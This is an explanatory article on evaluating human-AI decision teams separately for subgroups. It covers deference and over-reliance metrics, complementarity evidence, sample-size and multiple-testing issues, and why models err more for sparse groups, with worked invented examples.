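# Evaluating human-AI teams when deference and model error vary across subgroups

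## What does it mean to evaluate a human-AI team group by group?

In a human-AI team, either a person makes the final decision with advice from an AI system, or a system divides cases between a person and an AI. Courts, hospitals and lenders use such teams where people stay in charge, either by law or out of caution. Evaluating a team means asking whether it decides better than the person or the AI would alone. Evaluating it group by group means asking this separately for men and women, for example, or for younger and older patients. The answers can differ because the AI may err more often in one group than in another, and the person may follow its advice more readily in that group.

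A bail hearing shows how the pieces fit together. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at a first court appearance whether an arrested person gets a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or must post cash bail. At some hearings the judge also sees a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool. It takes in the person's age and criminal history, but neither race nor gender, and scores the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail, and the judge then decides. (Research in this field uses "AI" broadly enough to cover a formula of this sort as well as a large language model.)

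*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of making this decision: by a judge who hasn't seen the AI's recommendation (the human alone), by a judge who has (the AI-assisted human), and by following the recommendation without a judge (the AI alone). Researchers can study the AI alone without a court letting it decide cases, because they can compute its recommendation for every past case. The same comparison applies to a doctor who reads a scan alongside an AI's diagnosis.

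### Two kinds of error

Each way of deciding can produce two kinds of error. A false positive is an unnecessary intervention, such as cash bail for someone who would have returned to court and committed no crime, or treatment for a healthy patient. A false negative is a failure to intervene when intervention was necessary, such as a signature bond for someone who then commits a crime.

These errors rarely do equal harm, and the harm often falls on different people. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) gives the example of a lender. The lender bears most of the loss if it approves an applicant who later defaults, while the applicant bears most of the loss if the lender refuses someone who would have repaid.

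Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore score a way of deciding by its weighted errors:

risk = (share of cases that are false negatives) + ℓ × (share of cases that are false positives)

Here ℓ is the weight of one false positive relative to one false negative. In an invented example, a judge alone makes 10 false positives and 10 false negatives per 100 cases, and with advice makes 16 false positives and 6 false negatives. If the two errors count equally (ℓ = 1), the advice raises the total from 20 to 22 and does harm. If a false positive counts half as much as a false negative (ℓ = 0.5), the advice lowers the weighted total from 15 to 14 and helps. People who agree on the error counts can therefore disagree about whether the AI was an improvement, because they choose different values of ℓ.

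### Deference and deferral

Deference means following the AI's advice. Counting all agreement with the AI as deference can overstate it, because a person may have reached the same view independently. In Dane County, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of the hearings where the judge did not see it and 75.5% of those where the judge did, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway. Because chance determined which hearings included the recommendation, the difference of about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) estimates the net increase in agreement from showing it.

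Laboratory studies can observe more directly how advice affects individual decisions by asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that use this first answer. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to the AI's. The weight of advice, used for numerical estimates, is the fraction of the distance people move from their first answer toward the AI's. For example, someone who first values a house at $200,000, sees an AI estimate of $300,000 and settles on $250,000 has moved half the distance.

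None of these figures shows whether the person was wise to follow the AI, because judging that requires knowing when the AI was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The same person can do both, and an average rate of deference won't show this.

Deferral is different from deference, where a person goes along with the machine's answer. In deferral, the system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. For example, a hospital might let software clear the scans it classifies with high confidence and pass the doubtful ones to a radiologist.

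### Groups on both sides of the decision

A subgroup is a part of the population for which an evaluator reports performance separately, defined by a trait such as race, sex, age or skin tone. Its members are usually the people the decisions are about. The Dane County data cover 1,891 first-arrest cases, of which 40% involve white men, 39% non-white men, 13% white women and 8% non-white women. The smallest group has only about 150 cases, even before splitting them into hearings with and without the recommendation.

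The people who make the decisions also fall into groups. Liu and colleagues analysed 52 clinical studies and found that junior clinicians gained more from AI than senior ones, according to the abstract in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*. This result does not show which patients benefited, but the two kinds of group can overlap. If junior clinicians see most of the patients in one district, a difference between clinicians also appears as a difference between patients, and an evaluator who records only the clinicians' groups or only the patients' groups may misread its cause.

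### How often teams beat both their members

The usual hope for a human-AI team is complementarity, meaning that the team does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition in terms of average loss, a measure of error over a set of cases:

L(team) < min{ L(human), L(AI) }

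The standard is a relative one. A team that is right in 40% of cases meets it if its members manage 35% each.

Complementarity is possible only because people and AI systems make different mistakes. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, trace this to differences in information and capability. For example, a radiologist can talk to the patient, while the model has only the pixels of the X-ray. People can also learn a task from a few examples, while a model can detect small variations in data that people miss.

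The standard reference for evidence up to mid-2023 is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many experiments. It covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, found by searching three databases for work published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Effects were measured as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. On average, teams did better than the human alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the human or AI alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). These averages do not give the share of teams that achieved complementarity.

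The results varied widely between experiments, and much of the variation depended on whether the human or the AI was stronger alone. The team beat both by 0.46 when the human was stronger, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. At classifying images of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. This is still a hypothesis, but it matters for subgroups because a doctor may be stronger than the AI for one group of patients and weaker for another.

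Generative AI has not changed the overall picture. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code newer experiments, and by October 2026 had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Teams outperformed the human alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the effect sizes included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the team fell short of the better of the human or the AI by 0.35. Crowdworkers benefited less than other participants, so the benefit also varied with who made the decisions. Similarly, in medicine, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone.

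Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that such experiments give people little chance to learn when the AI is reliable. Among the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis, a typical study had one session, about 30 trials and no practice, and only 10 papers included a condition in which participants learned the right answer afterward. The pooled effect relative to the team's better member was +0.12 with that feedback and −0.17 without it. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study varied the feedback at random, so the argument is plausible but unproven. Courts and lenders could also provide only part of this feedback. A judge who sets cash bail, for example, does not find out how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond.

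*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports the most varied recent test, covering both deferral and deference. More than 420 lay participants and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 1,886 questions from nine sources on expert knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and detecting deception. The researchers dropped one source on which the model was almost perfect, used part of the remainder to set their routing rules, and tested on 952 questions.

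The deferral hybrids used the model's answer unless its confidence was low, and some versions also weighed the confidence of the human raters. The best hybrid was right on 69.3% of the test questions, against 68.9% for the AI alone and 49.9% for the majority answer of the human raters. Its gain over the AI alone was about four questions out of 952. The study had an estimated 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result is compatible with no gain. The possible gain was small in any case, because people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The model's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were, and on the deception tasks it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

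On deference, Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, with brief explanations, for questions on which it was least confident. Human accuracy on the 122 such test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about level with the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model's main answer was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The researchers attribute this gap to over-reliance, and their qualitative analysis supports them, since participants used the suggestion as a shortcut on tedious questions instead of checking it. But accuracy did not fall where the model was wrong, so the results are clearer evidence that the suggestions failed to help there than that they did harm. Errors might also have been distributed differently with expert participants or a different model.

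### Averages and groups

All these figures are averages over cases, and an average can be favourable even when some of the people in it are harmed. Suppose a person makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, 900 about members of group A and 100 about members of group B, and gets 80% right in each group when working alone. In group A, the AI is right in 120 of the 180 cases the person gets wrong, and wrong in 30 of the 720 the person gets right. In group B, it is right in 10 of the 20 cases the person gets wrong, and wrong in 30 of the 80 the person gets right. When the two disagree, the person follows the AI half the time in both groups. Deference then corrects 60 errors and introduces 15 in group A, but corrects 5 and introduces 15 in group B.

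| Share of correct decisions (invented example) | Human alone | AI alone | AI-assisted human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (900 cases) | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Group B (100 cases) | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Everyone | 80% | 87% | 83.5% |

The advice raised group B's error rate from 20% to 30%, but an evaluator who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that it helped. The person treated both groups the same way; the model was less accurate for group B. A similar gap could open with a model equally accurate for both groups if the person checked its advice carefully for group A and accepted it without question for group B. Ferrario and colleagues point out that researchers compute complementarity over a whole dataset, so overall gains can hide its failure in subgroups.

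The table also depends on knowing the right answer in every case. D'Amour recalls consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning in small loans, where repayment records existed only for applicants the loan officers had approved. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the data include outcomes only for people who received a particular decision. If loan officers refuse members of group B more often, the lender has repayment records for a smaller share of them, and a drop in accuracy like the one in the table could go unnoticed.

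## How is a team's performance measured within one group, and how many cases does that take?

Experimenters usually know the right answer in every case. Courts and lenders usually don't, and missing outcomes require other methods. When the right answers are known, the effect of AI advice on a group depends on how the person's errors overlap with the AI's in that group, and on which cases lead the person to switch to the AI's answer. A short formula combines these two factors.

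### The gain over the human alone

Take a yes-or-no decision in which the person answers alone, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. Assume that the person changes an answer only when the AI disagrees with it. Advice then makes no difference where the person and the AI are both right or both wrong. Where only the AI is right, switching to its answer corrects an error. Where only the person is right, switching introduces one. For any group,

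gain = P(AI right, human wrong) × a − P(AI wrong, human right) × b

The gain is the accuracy of the AI-assisted human minus that of the human alone, and the two probabilities are shares of the group's cases. The person switches at rate a when only the AI is right and at rate b when only the person is right. If the two rates are equal, the person gains only if the AI is more accurate than the person in that group.

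In the following invented example, group A makes up 90% of cases and group B 10%.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70% | 50% | 68.0% |
| Only the AI right | 12% | 8% | 11.6% |
| Only the human right | 12% | 25% | 13.3% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 17% | 7.1% |
| a (switches when only the AI is right) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| b (switches when only the human is right) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
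| Accuracy of the human alone | 82.0% | 75.0% | 81.3% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 82.0% | 58.0% | 79.6% |
| Accuracy of the AI-assisted human | 88.0% | 66.4% | 85.8% |

Overall, the team achieves complementarity: it is 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the human alone and 6.2 points more accurate than the AI alone. In group B, however, advice corrects errors in 6.4% of cases (0.08 × 0.8) and introduces errors in 15% (0.25 × 0.6), so the team is 8.6 points less accurate than the human alone.

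In group B, the AI is wrong more often than in group A where the person would have been right, perhaps because it had fewer similar cases to learn from, and the person accepts its wrong advice twice as often. To separate these two effects, an evaluator can calculate what group B's accuracy would be if the person switched answers at group A's rates. Accuracy would still fall, from 75.0% to 73.9%. The gain from advice is +6.0 points in group A and −8.6 in group B, a difference of 14.6 points, of which 7.1 come from the pattern of errors and 7.5 from deference. Training the person to treat group B's cases like group A's would therefore remove most of the harm but produce no benefit. With a at 0.8, advice helps group B only if b is below about 0.26.

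The split depends on which group's switching rates serve as the standard. If group B's rates are used, the pattern of errors accounts for 11.0 points and deference for 3.6, because the formula multiplies the two and a high b does more harm where the AI often misleads. An evaluator should say which standard the split uses. A higher b in group B does not prove that the person treats its members differently, since wrong advice may be harder to recognise in their cases.

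The formula assumes what Ferrario and colleagues call the reliance paradigm, in which the final answer must be either the person's or the AI's. But advice may also prompt someone to reconsider an answer even when the AI gave the same one, or to find a third answer where there are more than two options. If the person in the example corrected a tenth of the cases in which both were wrong, group B would gain another 1.7 points. An evaluator who has the final answers can check how often this happens before using the formula.

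### The published measures

The rates a and b correspond to measures that many experiments already report, although this literature usually speaks of "reliance" where the term here is deference. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios:

RAIR (relative AI reliance) = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

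RSR (relative self-reliance) = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

For a yes-or-no decision, a equals RAIR and b equals 1 − RSR. In the invented example, RAIR is 0.8 in both groups, while RSR is 0.7 in group A and 0.4 in group B. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 experimental papers, ten of which use this approach.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from a classifier. The researchers chose the reviews so that the classifier was right on half of them. About half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the classifier. Without highlights, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%, and accuracy fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it. With highlights, RAIR was 38.9% and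 RSR was 69.5%, and accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.3%. The difference in RAIR was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the small difference in RSR could easily be due to chance.

When the ratios are converted into switching rates, they show that participants without highlights switched in 29.6% of cases where only the AI was right and in 28.1% of cases where only they were right. This suggests that they barely distinguished good advice from bad, although the researchers took the RSR of 72% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. Neither ratio means much without the other, since a person who never changes an answer has a perfect RSR.

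Both rates also average over different kinds of cases. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, had laypeople screen 15 photographs of skin lesions, three of them cancers, with a model that was right on 12. When participants disagreed with the model, their willingness to switch depended on their first answer, because they preferred a false alarm to a missed cancer. Two groups of patients with different cancer rates could therefore have different values of a and b even if people treated every photograph the same way. Calculating the rates separately for advice to intervene and advice not to intervene avoids this problem and lets an evaluator weigh false positives and false negatives differently.

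Schemmer and colleagues point out that the team beats the AI alone when the AI errors the person catches outnumber the good recommendations the person rejects. In the invented example, the team beats the AI by 6.0 points in group A and by 8.4 in group B. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines complementarity as an improvement over the AI alone. By that definition, the team does better for group B than for group A, even though the person alone would have served group B best. The definition suits an organisation that would otherwise automate the decision, but it can't show whether introducing AI advice harmed anyone.

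### Why the agreement rate misleads

The simplest statistic is how often the final decision matches the AI's. In the invented example, this agreement rate is 89.2% in group A and 88.4% in group B, so an evaluator who tracked only agreement would see almost no difference between a group that gained 6.0 points and one that lost 8.6.

As in Dane County, most of this agreement would have occurred without advice. The person and the AI agree in 76% of group A's cases and 67% of group B's before any advice. Advice adds 13.2 percentage points of agreement in group A and 21.4 in group B, where most of the switches are mistakes.

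Knowing exactly how often a person follows an AI's recommendations is not enough to determine how many of the resulting decisions are correct. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, consider an AI that is correct in two-thirds of cases and a person who follows it in two-thirds. Every decision is correct if the person overrides exactly the wrong recommendations, but only a third are correct if all the overrides fall on correct recommendations.

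The older way to measure over-reliance is to split agreement by whether the AI was right. This is an improvement, but it still counts cases in which the person would have made the same mistake alone. It gives an over-reliance rate of 53% in group A and 76% in group B, although people gave up 30% and 60% of their right answers.

Accuracy can also mislead, because, as Schoeffer and colleagues observe, an intervention can raise it merely by making people follow the AI more, without improving their judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a possible case, in which adding written explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the study found no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.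 Following the AI more raises accuracy only if the AI is right in most of the cases where people change their answer. In a group where the AI is often wrong when the person is right, the same explanations could lower accuracy.

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) found that no style of explanation improved reliance over advice alone among 274 participants. Participants accepted wrong advice more often when explanations showed examples of similar cases, even though these explanations seemed to make the model easier to understand. If b rose by 0.1 in the invented example, group A would lose 1.2 points and group B would lose 2.5.

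### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

A person can lose accuracy by following the AI at the wrong overall rate, or by following at a sensible rate but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these losses with a method from statistical decision theory. They define the reliance level as the probability that the final decision follows the AI, given that the AI and the person's own answer differ. They then compare four scores:

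- The baseline is the better of the human alone and the AI alone.
- The benchmark is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and chooses the answer more likely to be right.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score that this ideal decision-maker could reach while following the AI exactly as often as the real person does.
- The actual score is that of the AI-assisted human.

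Reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the team's actual score, and comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which is the most that any combination of the human's and the AI's answers could add.

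Applied to the invented example, with an ideal decision-maker who recognises every error, the method gives these figures:

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.0% | 75.0% |
| Benchmark | 94.0% | 83.0% |
| Constrained benchmark | 92.8% | 69.6% |
| Actual score | 88.0% | 66.4% |
| Reliance loss | 1.2 points | 13.4 points |
| Discrimination loss | 4.8 points | 3.2 points |

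Discrimination loss is 40% of the possible improvement in both groups. The groups differ in reliance loss, which is 10% of the possible improvement in group A and 168% in group B. In group B, the person follows the AI in 65% of disagreements, but the AI is right in only 24% of them. If the person kept following the AI that often, even perfect judgement about which advice to accept would leave accuracy below the person's own 75%. A warning that the AI is unreliable for group B would be a sensible remedy there but would do little for group A.

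Guo and colleagues define over-reliance as following the AI more often than is ideal, whereas the term usually means following the AI when it is wrong. Which definition is used can change a diagnosis. They reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. In every condition, the teams did better than either the human or the AI alone, but they achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

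Another reanalysis covered an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from their answers. Researchers can't learn much about complementarity from such an experiment, however well people behave. It is also useful to check how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from people's answers within each group, because a task may leave plenty of room for improvement in one group and almost none in another.

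Some interventions change only how often people follow the AI. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested with 234 participants whether finding faults in an AI's explanations would teach people when to trust it. The exercise made people rely on the AI less without making their reliance more appropriate. Such a change could help a group that follows the AI too often and harm one that follows it about as often as it should.

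The benchmark is hardest to estimate in small groups. An evaluator has to estimate how likely each answer is to be right given everything the decision-maker sees. If every case is unique, as with text or images, the data contain only one example of each, and the ideal decision-maker appears to know every answer in advance. The benchmark in the table above was calculated this way, so it is an upper limit. Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower limit by grouping similar cases into clusters and treating each cluster as one signal. A group with 100 cases supports only a few clusters, so the two limits may be far apart.

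### How a first answer changes behaviour

All these measures require knowing what the person would have decided without the AI. Most researchers ask for an answer before showing the advice, and 20 of the 22 papers in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* include such a design. But giving a first answer may change how people use the advice, because they have already thought the case through and may not want to reverse themselves. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the low RAIR in their experiment.

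Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested how the timing of an AI's advice affects professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Some saw the AI's conclusions together with the image, and others had to record their own first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their answers. They also found the advice less useful, and when they disagreed with the AI they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The order made little difference for findings that threatened the animal's life.

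Other experiments disagree about whether this improves decisions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that designs that make people think before they accept advice ("cognitive forcing") reduced over-reliance compared with only showing explanations. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so a design could help some decision-makers more than others. Fogliato and colleagues cite one earlier study that found marginal gains in accuracy and another, on predicting re-arrest, that found no clear difference. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the re-arrest data, they found less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss among people who answered first. On that evidence, answering first makes people follow the AI at a better rate but doesn't help them see when it is wrong.

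In an evaluation by group, the experiment may understate both benefit and harm. Suppose answering before seeing the AI's conclusion lowers a and b by a third. In the invented example, the gain in group A shrinks from 6.0 to 4.0 points, and the loss in group B shrinks from 8.6 to 5.7. If a hospital displays the AI's conclusion as soon as a scan opens, patients in group B will fare worse than expected from the experiment.

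An evaluator can avoid the problem by showing advice in a random half of cases and comparing accuracy with and without it. This estimates the gain in each group under normal working conditions, but not a and b, because nobody knows what the person would have answered alone in a particular case. Schemmer and colleagues suggest predicting the missing first answer with a model trained on unaided decisions, which adds the model's errors. With chatbots, researchers can also record whether users click on sources or ask follow-up questions. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, heavy reliance with little checking may indicate over-reliance. In the most informative design, some people answer before seeing the advice, others see it immediately, and a comparison group gets no advice.

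### How many decisions a group needs

Small groups make all these estimates imprecise. Suppose an evaluator assigns cases at random to two arms, one with advice and one without. The standard formula for the number of independent decisions per arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies in the two arms. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a fall from 75% to 70% takes about 1,250 decisions per arm. These must all come from the group in question, so if the group is a tenth of all cases, the study needs about 12,500 decisions per arm in total. Detecting a fall half as large, from 75% to 72.5%, takes about 4,850 decisions per arm from the group.

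The Dane County trial had about 150 cases involving non-white women, or about 75 per arm. For a rate near 75%, that is enough to detect a change of about 20 points with 80% power. A smaller harm to this group could easily go unnoticed.

Recording a first answer before showing the advice reduces the number of cases needed, because each case then supplies both an unaided and an aided decision. If advice turns 10% of answers from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, about 460 cases are enough to detect the 5-point fall in accuracy, compared with 2,500 across two arms. However, giving a first answer may change people's behaviour, and the evaluator has to weigh that against the benefit of needing fewer cases.

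The estimate of a uses only the cases where the AI alone is right, and the estimate of b uses only those where the human alone is right. In the invented group B, the AI alone is right in about 100 of 1,250 decisions, which gives a 95% confidence interval for a of about ±8 percentage points. The human alone is right in about 310, which gives an interval for b of about ±5 points.

Failing to detect harm is weak evidence of safety. A study needs about 1,180 decisions per arm in the group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point fall when advice makes no difference, nearly as many as it needs to detect such a fall. An evaluator who wants to claim that advice is safe for a group should therefore choose the largest acceptable harm in advance and check whether the confidence interval excludes it.

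A significant effect in one set of cases and a non-significant effect in another do not show that the effects differ. Showing that requires a test of the difference itself. Xu and colleagues found a gain of 17.4 points where the model was right (46 questions, p = 0.006) and 5.3 points where it was wrong (76 questions, p = 0.213). Those p-values imply a standard error of roughly 7.6 points for the 12.1-point difference, so chance alone could plausibly account for it. Comparing significance between a large group and a small one is misleading for the same reason, since almost any effect is significant in the large group and almost none is in the small one. If accuracy falls by 5 points in a group that makes up a tenth of cases and stays at 82% among everyone else, detecting that difference takes about 1,350 decisions per arm in the smaller group.

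### Many decisions by the same people

The formula assumes independent decisions, but a few people usually make many decisions each. One judge may follow nearly every recommendation and another hardly any, so a second decision by the same judge adds less information than a decision by a new one. If an evaluator assigns whole people to an arm, the required number of decisions grows by the design effect:

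design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of decisions per person in the group, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how much more alike two decisions by one person are than decisions by different people. If each person makes 20 decisions and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so each arm needs about 2,440 decisions instead of 1,250.

This correction can be large. The veterinary study collected about 25,000 judgements from 19 radiologists, 1,320 each. With a ρ of only 0.01, those judgements would carry as much information as about 1,800 independent ones. It is often better to show each person advice in some cases and withhold it in others, because differences in general skill then cancel out and only differences in how people respond to advice remain.

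Cases also repeat, since all the radiologists saw the same 40 X-rays, and only 91 of the 1,320 possible findings were present. If a tenth of the images had come from one breed, the evidence about that breed would have rested on four dogs. Adding radiologists would improve the estimate of how people respond to those four images, but it would add little evidence about the breed as a whole. An evaluator therefore needs enough different cases from every group as well as enough people.

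A model can account for repeated decisions by allowing for correlation within each person. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) does this for 206 trials from 27 participants in which the first answer differed from the AI's. People who were more confident in their first answer were clearly less likely to switch (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). The estimate of how this relationship differed between two kinds of support was much less precise (ratio 0.94, interval 0.56 to 1.59), so the relationship could be much weaker or much stronger under one kind than the other. Testing whether deference differs between groups involves the same kind of comparison, so data that answer the overall question well may provide almost no information about group differences.

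### Many groups at once

Measuring accuracy by one trait at a time can hide a problem in a group defined by two. In Dane County, non-white women account for 8% of cases, all women for 21% and all non-white people for 47%. If advice lowered accuracy by 10 points among non-white women and didn't change it for anyone else, accuracy would fall by 3.8 points among all women and 1.7 points among all non-white people.

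Reporting separate results for such intersecting groups quickly increases the number of cases needed. If a group makes up a tenth of cases, splitting it evenly by sex doubles the required study size from 12,500 to 25,000 decisions per arm, and splitting it again into two equal age bands raises it to 50,000.

Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if advice affects nobody. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Keeping 80% power then takes about 2,400 decisions per arm in each group instead of 1,250. If the study can't grow, the correction makes it more likely to miss real harm, which may be the worse mistake. A reasonable compromise is to name a few groups in advance for strict testing and treat the rest as a search for problems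 that a later study can check. In that search, an evaluator can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. This method misses fewer real effects than Bonferroni.

Partial pooling takes a different approach. It starts from the idea that effects in different groups are probably related, and moves each group's estimate toward the average:

pooled estimate = w × (group's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (average across groups)

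w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here, s is the standard error of the group's own estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across groups, which the analyst estimates from all the groups together. Precise estimates move very little, and imprecise ones move much more. This reduces false alarms and, on average across many groups, brings the estimates closer to the truth.

Partial pooling can also hide harm to the smallest groups. Suppose the average effect is a gain of 4.5 points, τ is 4 points and one group's own estimate is a loss of 8.6 points. With about 1,000 cases per arm, the standard error is near 2 points and the pooled estimate for that group is a loss of 6.0. With about 115 cases per arm, the standard error is near 6 points and the pooled estimate is a gain of 0.5, which comes almost entirely from other groups' results. Evaluators who use partial pooling should therefore publish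 each group's own estimate, with its number of cases and confidence interval, beside the pooled one.

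## Why do models err more where data are sparse?

In both invented examples so far, the AI was less accurate for group B than for group A. The usual explanation, that the developers had too few examples from the smaller group, is often partly right. But data can be sparse in different ways, and collecting more does not always help.

### Small groups, unusual cases and rare outcomes

A dataset may contain few members of a group. It may also have low data density around a particular case, meaning that few examples resemble it, whichever group the person belongs to. Or it may have class imbalance, meaning that it contains few examples of an outcome, such as default or cancer.

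Suppose a lender trains a model on 10,000 past loans, of which 500 went to borrowers under 25 and 200 ended in default. If younger borrowers have similar incomes and debts to older ones, and repay or default for the same reasons, the model can also learn about them from thousands of older borrowers' loans. A 50-year-old who lives on book royalties belongs to a much larger age group but may resemble nobody in the data. Defaults are scarce at every age. If young borrowers default at the average rate, only 10 of their 500 loans ended in default. A model that predicted repayment for all 500 would be right 98% of the time without having learned anything about which young borrowers default.

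### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a model's error in each group into three parts:

group error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that would remain even in the best possible prediction from the recorded variables, because people with identical records can have different outcomes. Bias comes from a model whose form does not suit the pattern in the data, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Variance comes from chance in which examples the developers collected, since another sample of the same size would have produced a somewhat different model.

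For yes-or-no predictions, the sum is exact only if noise and variance are weighted. Suppose, for example, that 80% of patients with a certain record have a disease. The best prediction is that they all have it, which is wrong 20% of the time. A small training set may have a 30% chance of producing a model that classifies these patients as healthy. The expected error is then 38% (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80%). If a larger training set lowers that chance to 5%, the expected error falls to 23%. More data of the same kind cannot bring it below 20%.

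More examples reduce variance. Reducing noise requires measuring new variables, and reducing bias requires a more suitable model. Chen and colleagues show that if noise differs between two groups, a model without new variables can equalise their errors only by predicting less well than it could for at least one of them.

Chen and colleagues applied this analysis to US census records, with a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. The fitted curves suggest that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negatives and 8 in false positives. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women but only 16% of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables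 may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, finer job categories could help more than a larger sample.

### Learning curves by group

A learning curve shows how error falls as the training set grows. Chen and colleagues found that a simple power law fitted their group errors well:

error = c + k·n^(−β)

Here n is the number of training examples from the group, k and β describe how high the curve starts and how quickly it falls, and c is the floor, the noise and bias that remain however large n becomes. In an invented example with c = 10%, k = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve gives these errors:

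| Training examples from the group | Error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20% |
| 400 | 15% |
| 1,600 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 11% |
| 40,000 | 10.5% |

If group A has 10,000 training examples and group B has 400, the model errs in 11% of group A's cases and 15% of group B's, although the task is equally hard in both. Adding 1,200 examples to each group would lower the error rate by 2.5 percentage points in group B and by less than 0.1 points in group A.

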